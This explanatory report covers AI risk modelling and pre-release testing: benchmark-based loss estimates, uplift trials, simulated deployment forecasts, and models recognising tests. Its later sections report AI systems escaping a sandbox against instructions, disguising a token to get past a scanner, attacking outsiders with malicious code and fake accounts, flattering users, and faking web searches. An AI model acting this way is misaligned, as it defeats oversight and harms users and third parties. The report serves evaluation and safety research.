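A test measures what an AI model can do. To estimate harm, assessors also need figures for what happens outside the test, such as how many people would misuse the model and how often they would succeed. They combine these figures with the test results in a risk model, which sets out explicitly how a system's capabilities could cause harm. Hardly anyone has measured how test scores relate to real events, so most of the figures come from expert judgement and the harm estimates are very uncertain.

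### Why a benchmark score isn't a risk

Suppose two AI models get the same score on a test of hacking skill. One developer sells its model only to vetted security firms, while the other lets anyone download its model. The downloadable model will probably do more harm. The harm also depends on which targets the users choose, how good the targets' defences are, and what the users could have done without the model.

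Uplift, the improvement in someone's performance due to AI, varies between users, so a single figure can't describe them all. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people acting alone gain information from AI but still lack the skill to carry out an attack, whereas organised groups can pool the skills and equipment to use that information. States gain less in relative terms because they already employ experts, but even a small improvement could matter more when combined with their resources.

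If people can already get equally good help elsewhere, releasing a new model adds little risk. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial designed around this point. Novices had five hours to plan a dangerous biological project with the help of either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing rival model, and the company compared their scores. Comparing Beam users with people who had no AI would instead have measured Beam's total contribution.

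The simplest way to turn a test result into an estimate of risk is to ask experts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models reach several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A developer can check whether its model passes that test, but the fivefold increase in risk is the experts' judgement. The two percentages don't show whether they expected more attempts, more successes or worse outbreaks.

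### From a benchmark to an annual loss

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide the path from test results to harm into parts that experts can estimate separately. They developed their six-step method on cyberattacks, where harm is easy to express in dollars.

They begin by choosing scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and method would give about 560, so they keep a small set that is realistic, has precedents, and gives AI a way to help. They then break each scenario into four factors:

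expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × loss per success

The third step is to estimate each factor for a world without AI, using incident records, case studies and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

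The table shows how the calculation works, with invented numbers. No factor rises by more than half, but the expected loss more than triples.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 240 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 50 | 75 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | × 1.2 |
| Expected annual loss | $100 million | $324 million | × 3.24 |

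The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances of success at each stage, because every stage has to work. If AI raises the chance of success at each of five stages from 50% to 60%, the chance for the whole attack rises from 3.1% (0.5⁵) to 7.8% (0.6⁵). But if another stage nearly always fails and AI doesn't help with it, the total would stay low, and a benchmark that covers only the other stages would not show this.

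The figures with AI come from the fourth and fifth steps. Murray and colleagues choose a benchmark for each factor, rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and to estimate the factor if attackers had that model. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again. A developer can then test a new model, find the hardest task it solves, and look up the corresponding factors without consulting the experts again.

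In the last step, Murray and colleagues turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they use one whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

If an expert thinks 60 attempts a year is most likely and is certain that the number is between 30 and 150, the mean is (30 + 4 × 60 + 150)/6 = 70. The mean is higher than the best guess because the range extends further above 60 than below it.

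A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of annual losses, which a modeller can use to estimate, for example, the probability of losing more than $1 billion.

A Bayesian network combines the parts of the estimate. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two stages 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. Each stage then works half the time on average, so treating the stages as independent would give the attack a 25% chance of success. A network that includes skill as a shared cause gives 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 34%. In Murray and colleagues' networks, the main shared cause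 is the benchmark score, since a more capable AI model can raise several factors at once.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. It uses two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). It estimates losses for the best AI results as of October 2025 (55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench) and for a hypothetical AI that solves every task.

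In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and significantly higher still with the hypothetical AI. None of the four factors explained the increase across all scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, partly because of how the estimators expressed uncertainty. If the baseline has a best guess of 60 attempts and a range of 30 to 150, its mean is 70. An estimator who thinks AI helps slightly might raise the best guess to 62 but give a range of only 50 to 74, which lowers the mean to 62. The estimators also thought that the AI tools of the time might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, so some of the decrease may reflect a real judgement.

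Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. With ten factors and five benchmark tasks, each expert had up to 50 estimates to make, twice. The resulting distribution of losses was so lopsided that its mean lay above the middle half of the values. For example, ten equally likely losses of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 78 have a mean of 10, although nine of them are 5 or less. Such a mean depends mostly on the rare large losses, which are the hardest to estimate. The experts' uncertainty also grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

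Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They assumed that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities and left out most of the ways defenders might respond, which would tend to make the estimates too high. They also left out many kinds of attack, which would make the total too low, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

### Experts simulated by a language model

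For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a tester of companies' security, and asked it for estimates in each role. This is much cheaper than recruiting people. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes the same idea for risk estimation generally, argues that the low cost would let assessors estimate far more risks.

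In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied to give the expected loss. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the loss per success were all 70% lower, the expected loss would be about 37 times lower (1/0.3³). In places, the two groups' estimates of the increase in risk differed more than tenfold. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less danger from an AI that solves a harder task, although the question stated that it solves all the easier ones too.

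Murray and colleagues also tested the simulated experts for consistency. They took AI models with known results on both Cybench and BountyBench, which measure similar abilities, and estimated the uplift from each result separately. The two estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. A large gap would have cast doubt on the estimates, but a small gap doesn't show that either is right. If the true uplift were 40 points, estimates of 20 and 23 would pass the test. Both estimates came from the same language model, trained on the same data, so any mistaken assumption about how attackers work would affect both.

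Human experts' estimates can't establish whether simulated experts are accurate, because nobody has checked the human estimates against outcomes either. If two groups' estimates differ tenfold, at least one must be wrong by a factor of three or more, but the comparison can't show which. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on a workshop of 22 risk-modelling experts, add that simulated experts are built on the same kind of system they help to assess. A very capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and give misleading answers.

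### A network for setting thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks to work out when AI has made a threat intolerable. The networks describe the wider situation around an attack. The paper's case study of phishing (tricking people with fake messages) covers how AI makes the messages more convincing and more numerous, and how AI-based filters help stop them.

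The network's output is a probability that a regulator or developer can compare with a limit. Suppose a government requires a pause if there is more than a 10% chance that AI will add $1 billion a year to losses from phishing, and the network's estimate is 6%. A red team then gets a result that is three times as likely if AI will cause those extra losses as if it won't. The odds rise from 6:94 to 18:94, a probability of about 16%, which is over the limit. All these numbers are invented, and Jackson and colleagues don't propose a definitive threshold.

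Adding more real-world factors makes the network harder to fill in. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far more than experts could supply. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

Murray and colleagues' scenarios are better suited to finding the stage of an attack at which a safeguard would help most than to showing that a risk is below a limit. As the workshop paper points out, a model of a few selected scenarios tends to give a lower bound on the total risk, so the total could exceed the limit even if the model's result is below it.

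### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

A controlled trial can replace some of these judgements with measurements. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and leading language models with safety classifiers switched off, while the 76 in the other could use the internet but not language models. They worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that model the skills needed to produce a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the people who judged success didn't know who had used AI.

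The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants.

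Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. The evidence therefore favours a modest benefit over none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support, and the result for the core tasks is an example.

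Computer-based tests can produce much larger figures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on 57 novices who answered questions or did computer-based tasks. AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, according to the comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). That figure and the 1.4 measure different things, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of how much AI's benefit shrinks in a laboratory. But an assessor who used 4.16 in a risk model as the increase in successful laboratory work would have no evidence for it.

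*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) analysed participants' conversations with the AI in the laboratory trial. It found that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate on the same kind of advice. The trial therefore can't show that current models give novices little help. Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks because a developer can run one on every new model, while a trial takes months and applies only to the models used in it.

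Even a current trial would fill in only part of a risk model. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 could replace an expert's guess about how much AI helps novices in the laboratory, but the modeller would still have to estimate how many people would try, what else they would need, and how much harm they would do.

### Linked factors, scarce data and missing events

Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, but according to the workshop paper, modellers can rarely justify this. For example, an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. Murray and colleagues concede that more people would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often, but their calculation does not account for this.

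Assuming that the errors in different factors are independent can make an estimate look far too certain. As in the chatbot's event tree, the range is much wider when all the errors go in the same direction than when they are independent. Modellers could estimate how the errors in each pair of factors are related, but four factors have six pairs and ten factors have 45, and each of those estimates would also be uncertain.

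There are few outcomes to check an estimate against. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a 1.5% annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic would take about 200 years without one, and AI models would have changed greatly long before then. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data, but attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. The workshop paper warns that the baseline rate at which attacks succeed without AI will also become harder to measure as attackers adopt it.

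Murray and colleagues suggest recording predictions before controlled trials and looking for changes large enough for security firms to notice. A trial could then show that one factor in the estimate was badly wrong, which is useful even if the total stays untested.

The hardest events to include are those that nobody has thought of. Modellers sometimes add an allowance for unknown routes to an outcome, similar to Kaplan and Garrick's category "other", but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the omission of unimagined events is the central weakness of AI risk analysis. They warn against Nassim Taleb's "Lucretius problem", the belief that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

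One proposed way to estimate harm from unprecedented events is to have one group invent detailed catastrophes while insurance underwriters separately estimate each one's likelihood and cost. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism, using imaginary attacks specified down to the street corner. Suppose the underwriters give an event that has never happened a 1 in 200 chance each year and a cost of $40 billion. That event adds $200 million to the expected annual loss, whereas an estimate based only on past losses would count it as zero. The process can also calm fears if the underwriters find that a frightening scenario depends on too many unlikely steps.

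Carpenter and colleagues accept that this can't remove the deepest uncertainty. Each new story accounts for one previously unimagined event, but nobody knows how many remain. The underwriters have no record of claims for AI catastrophes, so their figures are judgements too. Adding detail also makes a story more convincing but less likely, since every detail has to come true. A figure for an attack on one street corner is useful only if someone also estimates how many similar attacks it represents.

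### The use of a weak estimate

A developer who relies on a test score alone still makes assumptions about attackers, targets and defences, but doesn't have to write them down. Murray and colleagues argue that putting numbers on such assumptions opens them to challenge. A claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to disprove, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, the modellers have to find out which estimate was wrong.

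The cyber study shows how this can direct research. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the cost of an attack, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. Even so, better data on the number of attackers would probably improve the estimate more than another benchmark of hacking skill. But adding detail can mislead readers when the data are poor, because a long list of factors looks precise even if most of them are guesses.

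Comparisons between safeguards may be more reliable than estimates of total loss. The workshop paper recommends building several risk models on different assumptions and checking whether they rank the safeguards in the same order, even if their estimates of the loss differ. In the four-factor formula, a safeguard that halves the probability of success halves the expected loss, whatever the other three numbers are, provided attackers don't react. If they try twice as often, the expected loss stays the same.

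## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

Developers can predict the rate of common misbehaviour in ordinary conversations fairly well, usually to within a factor of two to five. They do much worse with rare failures, new abilities and problems that nobody thought to measure. A forecast of behaviour is easier to check than an estimate of harm, because developers can count what the model does after release.

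### Replaying real conversations

Failure rates on deliberately difficult prompts don't represent ordinary use, so Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a more representative method on OpenAI's ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. For example, if someone had asked the current model three questions about a tax form, the new model would get all three questions and the first two answers, and write the third answer.

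An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A grader, another language model with fixed instructions, then measures how often each known kind appears. These rates are the forecast. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with the earlier models GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were forms of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were forms of dishonesty or related conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts cover only part of the model's use because the researchers excluded business customers, conversations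 with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

The maker of the symptom chatbot could use the same method whenever the developer of its rented language model issues an update. Real patients' messages would include the confused and incomplete descriptions that written test cases tend to leave out. The method wouldn't help with the chatbot's first release, because there would be no earlier conversations to replay.

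### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's standard hard prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the hard prompts 54%.

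Those percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the hard prompts 7. Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparable cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

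The simulation can also predict the rates themselves. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates across 60 cases (20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases). They calculated it on a logarithmic scale, so that a tenfold difference counts equally for rare and common kinds.

A forecast can easily achieve a high correlation when some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, because separating the common kinds from the rare ones is enough. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

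The simulation came closer than that simple forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. It did better where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, coming closer for 8 of 11 kinds, compared with 3 of 9 where rates changed less. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts.

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
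|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

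The scoring method gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation's score rose a lot because it correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often, but fell by about as much because it predicted that invented facts would halve when they increased.

The largest error was in the last row. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. It did this 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the prediction would have been off by only a factor of three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

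To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The forecasts for several kinds of misbehaviour were still badly wrong, so the main problem was that the simulated environment differed from the real product, for instance in how the tools worked, and not that users had started asking different things. If the environment had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since corrected what the researchers suspect was the main difference.

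Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, but they later improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, the day before they first looked at the results. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late for a developer to use in deciding on the release. The original forecasts were not significantly better than the hard prompts. For earlier models, the researchers ran the simulations after the models were already in use.

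### Tools and outside testers

Replay is harder when a model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one session, and the researchers can't restore all of those systems to their earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage they are trying to forecast. They therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

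The inventing model worked much better when it had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge compared a real continuation of each session with a simulated one. When the inventing model had all these aids, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it did so only 11.6% of the time. However, the judge and the inventing model were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same flaws.

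Outside testers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. An outside group could use this method as a rough check on a developer's claims, though the researchers haven't tested whether it works as well for other companies' models.

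### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in every 10 million conversations, and the developer replays 1 million. The chance that none of the replays contains the failure is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90.5%

Suppose a failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations, and a developer replays 1 million conversations before release. The failure has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in the test. If the product handled 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day after release. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

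An audit may miss a behaviour that appears only once. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched the 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They had assumed that the audit would reliably detect anything that occurred at least ten times. To be confident of ten occurrences in the sample, they needed an expected number of about 20, or one in 35,000 conversations. The search therefore can't rule out rarer misbehaviour. At 100 million conversations a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 3,000 times a day.

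The evidence that the audit detects new problems comes mainly from one case. The fake web searches first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit detected them when the researchers later simulated that release. The searches were fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would detect rarer or better-hidden problems. Graders also identify some kinds of deception by reading the model's written reasoning, but a future model's reasoning might not show what the model is doing.

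Developers can find some rare failures by replaying more of the past conversations in which they expect trouble, then correcting the estimated failure rate for this oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and only in those about medicines, which make up one conversation in 1,000. It then occurs in one in 10,000 conversations about medicines, so replaying 30,000 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing it. This works only if developers guess correctly where to look. If the failure depends on a new ability, such as using a tool the old model didn't have, the old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger it.

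### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It makes forecasting harder because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Bengio and colleagues report that models tell tests from real use more often than they used to, which has made testing before release less reliable.

Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to another copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

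A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. The rate at which GPT-5.2 stated in its written reasoning that it was being tested ranged from 1.2% to 26.8% across groups of tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Replayed conversations had much lower rates than the traditional tests on every measure, and all were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real use. This is one of the clearest advantages of replaying conversations, although a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

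A model's written reasoning can also understate how often it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. In an experiment by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, models misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the models' awareness and observed the effect.

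Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. Suppose a model deceives people in 5% of tests, and its developer wants to claim that it does so in less than 10% of real use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is

5% − (−20%) = 25%

The model would pass the test and still break the limit. The −20 points are an assumption made for this example.

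Some conclusions from tests hold even when a model behaves differently in use. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. The test is weaker evidence of how often the model would do so in use, though it may still set an upper or lower limit if the testers know whether detecting a test makes the behaviour more or less frequent. Tests give the weakest support to a claim that some bad behaviour is rare enough to accept, because the model may be suppressing that behaviour during the test. For scenarios that exist only as tests, there may be no comparable real use from which to estimate how much behaviour differs.

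Averaging more test results doesn't show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. A model that always misbehaves in tests and never in real use would misbehave 50% of the time on an equal mixture of test-like and realistic prompts. So would a model that misbehaves half the time in both. Testers can tell the two models apart only by comparing how each behaves on the two kinds of prompt.

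Developers don't always publish that comparison. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers can't correct the test results for it and know only that they should have less confidence in them.

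### A flattering update

Some failures go undetected before release because nobody tests for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said the following week that the standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers felt something was slightly wrong with its manner, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the test and trial results over the expert testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

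The trial used real people with real questions, so it was about as realistic as a test can be. It failed because it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. The training had the same weakness, since the update used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Replaying old conversations would probably have produced plenty of flattering replies, but a grader would have counted them only if told to, or if the audit had recognised flattery as a problem.

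OpenAI now tracks some related harms, with mixed success. GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence three times as often as the simulation had forecast.

### A model that kept trying

The second failure involved an ability that earlier models lacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model passed the company's existing tests but misbehaved during limited use by employees, in ways those tests had not revealed.

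In one case, the model was working on a public challenge to improve the training of a small language model. Under the challenge's rules, participants post their results on the code-sharing site GitHub, but the model had been instructed to post only to an internal chat channel. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier between it and outside systems, then got through and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so a weak sandbox had been enough to contain them.

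In another case, a scanner detected a password-like token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, reassembled them later, and stated that it did this to get past the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss such a plan because each step may look harmless.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and reviewers rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

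The new tests are good evidence that OpenAI reduced the problems it had already seen, but weaker evidence about what the next, more persistent model will do. Replaying conversations with older models would probably not have helped much, since those models stopped at the barrier and left no record of what might happen an hour later. The limited release did more to reveal the problem, but it worked as a test only because OpenAI was watching and could withdraw the model. The model's results had already reached the public, and other participants in the challenge copied its method.

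### Realism against containment

A test of what a model would do in a real attacker's hands is more realistic if the model has an attacker's tools, including internet access, but those tools also allow it to harm people outside the test. A sealed environment is safer, but the model may recognise that it is being tested, or fail because it lacks something a real attacker would have.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve hacking exercises, with the safeguards that normally block such work switched off. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes nine of these to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model.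 In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI knows of no harm that resulted.

AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and Muncaster lists several other causes that AISI identified. The agents had no specific instruction to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The exercises were almost impossible to solve, which may have pushed the agents towards more inventive methods.

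The conditions were unusual, so the 10 runs in 122 can't be used to predict how often the released products would do such things. The runs do show that the agents could carry out a sustained attack on outsiders and would attempt one in some circumstances.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 believed the people were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

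Evaluation awareness can therefore distort a test in either direction. A model may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, or badly because it assumes that nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour of the second kind on the grounds that the model would have behaved better in real use, because a model could also behave badly after release if it wrongly concludes that it is in a simulation.

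Sometimes the testers make the first mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in a set the search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

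UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming most testing around the start of October. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI monitors each run as it happens, so that staff can stop an agent before it goes further. It also reassessed the design of its tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

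Clearer instructions made malicious actions rare in AISI's simulated exercises with GPT-6 Astra, but even a rare attack would matter if the agent had a live connection. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, passwords that expire quickly, and emergency shutdown procedures that staff have tried out.

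Containment makes tests less realistic, especially tests of what a determined attacker could achieve online. Testers can restore some realism with simulated websites and tools like those in OpenAI's coding study, which let an agent attempt an attack without reaching anyone. But if the agent notices the simulation, testers again have to work out how its behaviour would differ in real use.

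## Can emergent behaviour be found before release?

Testers can find some emergent behaviour before release, but mostly when someone has already seen or imagined something like it. AI researchers use the word "emergent" in three senses. An emergent ability appears in large models but not in smaller ones. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that a model learns from training on something unrelated. The emergent behaviour of a system comes from how its parts interact, as when the symptom chatbot's filter deletes the instruction to call an ambulance.

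### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On arithmetic problems, for example, scores stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes, then rose sharply in larger models. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a developer could plan its safeguards around small models and then train a large one with an unexpected, dangerous ability.

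Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each symbol | Accuracy on the whole answer |
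|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When a test gives no partial credit, steady improvement in how often a model gets each symbol right looks like a sudden leap in how often it gets the whole answer right. Small tests exaggerate the leap, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will usually score zero on 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

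Partial credit can therefore warn a developer that an ability is coming, but it doesn't make the ability appear any more gradually. An attack with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails, so the danger depends on the figures in the right-hand column of the table.

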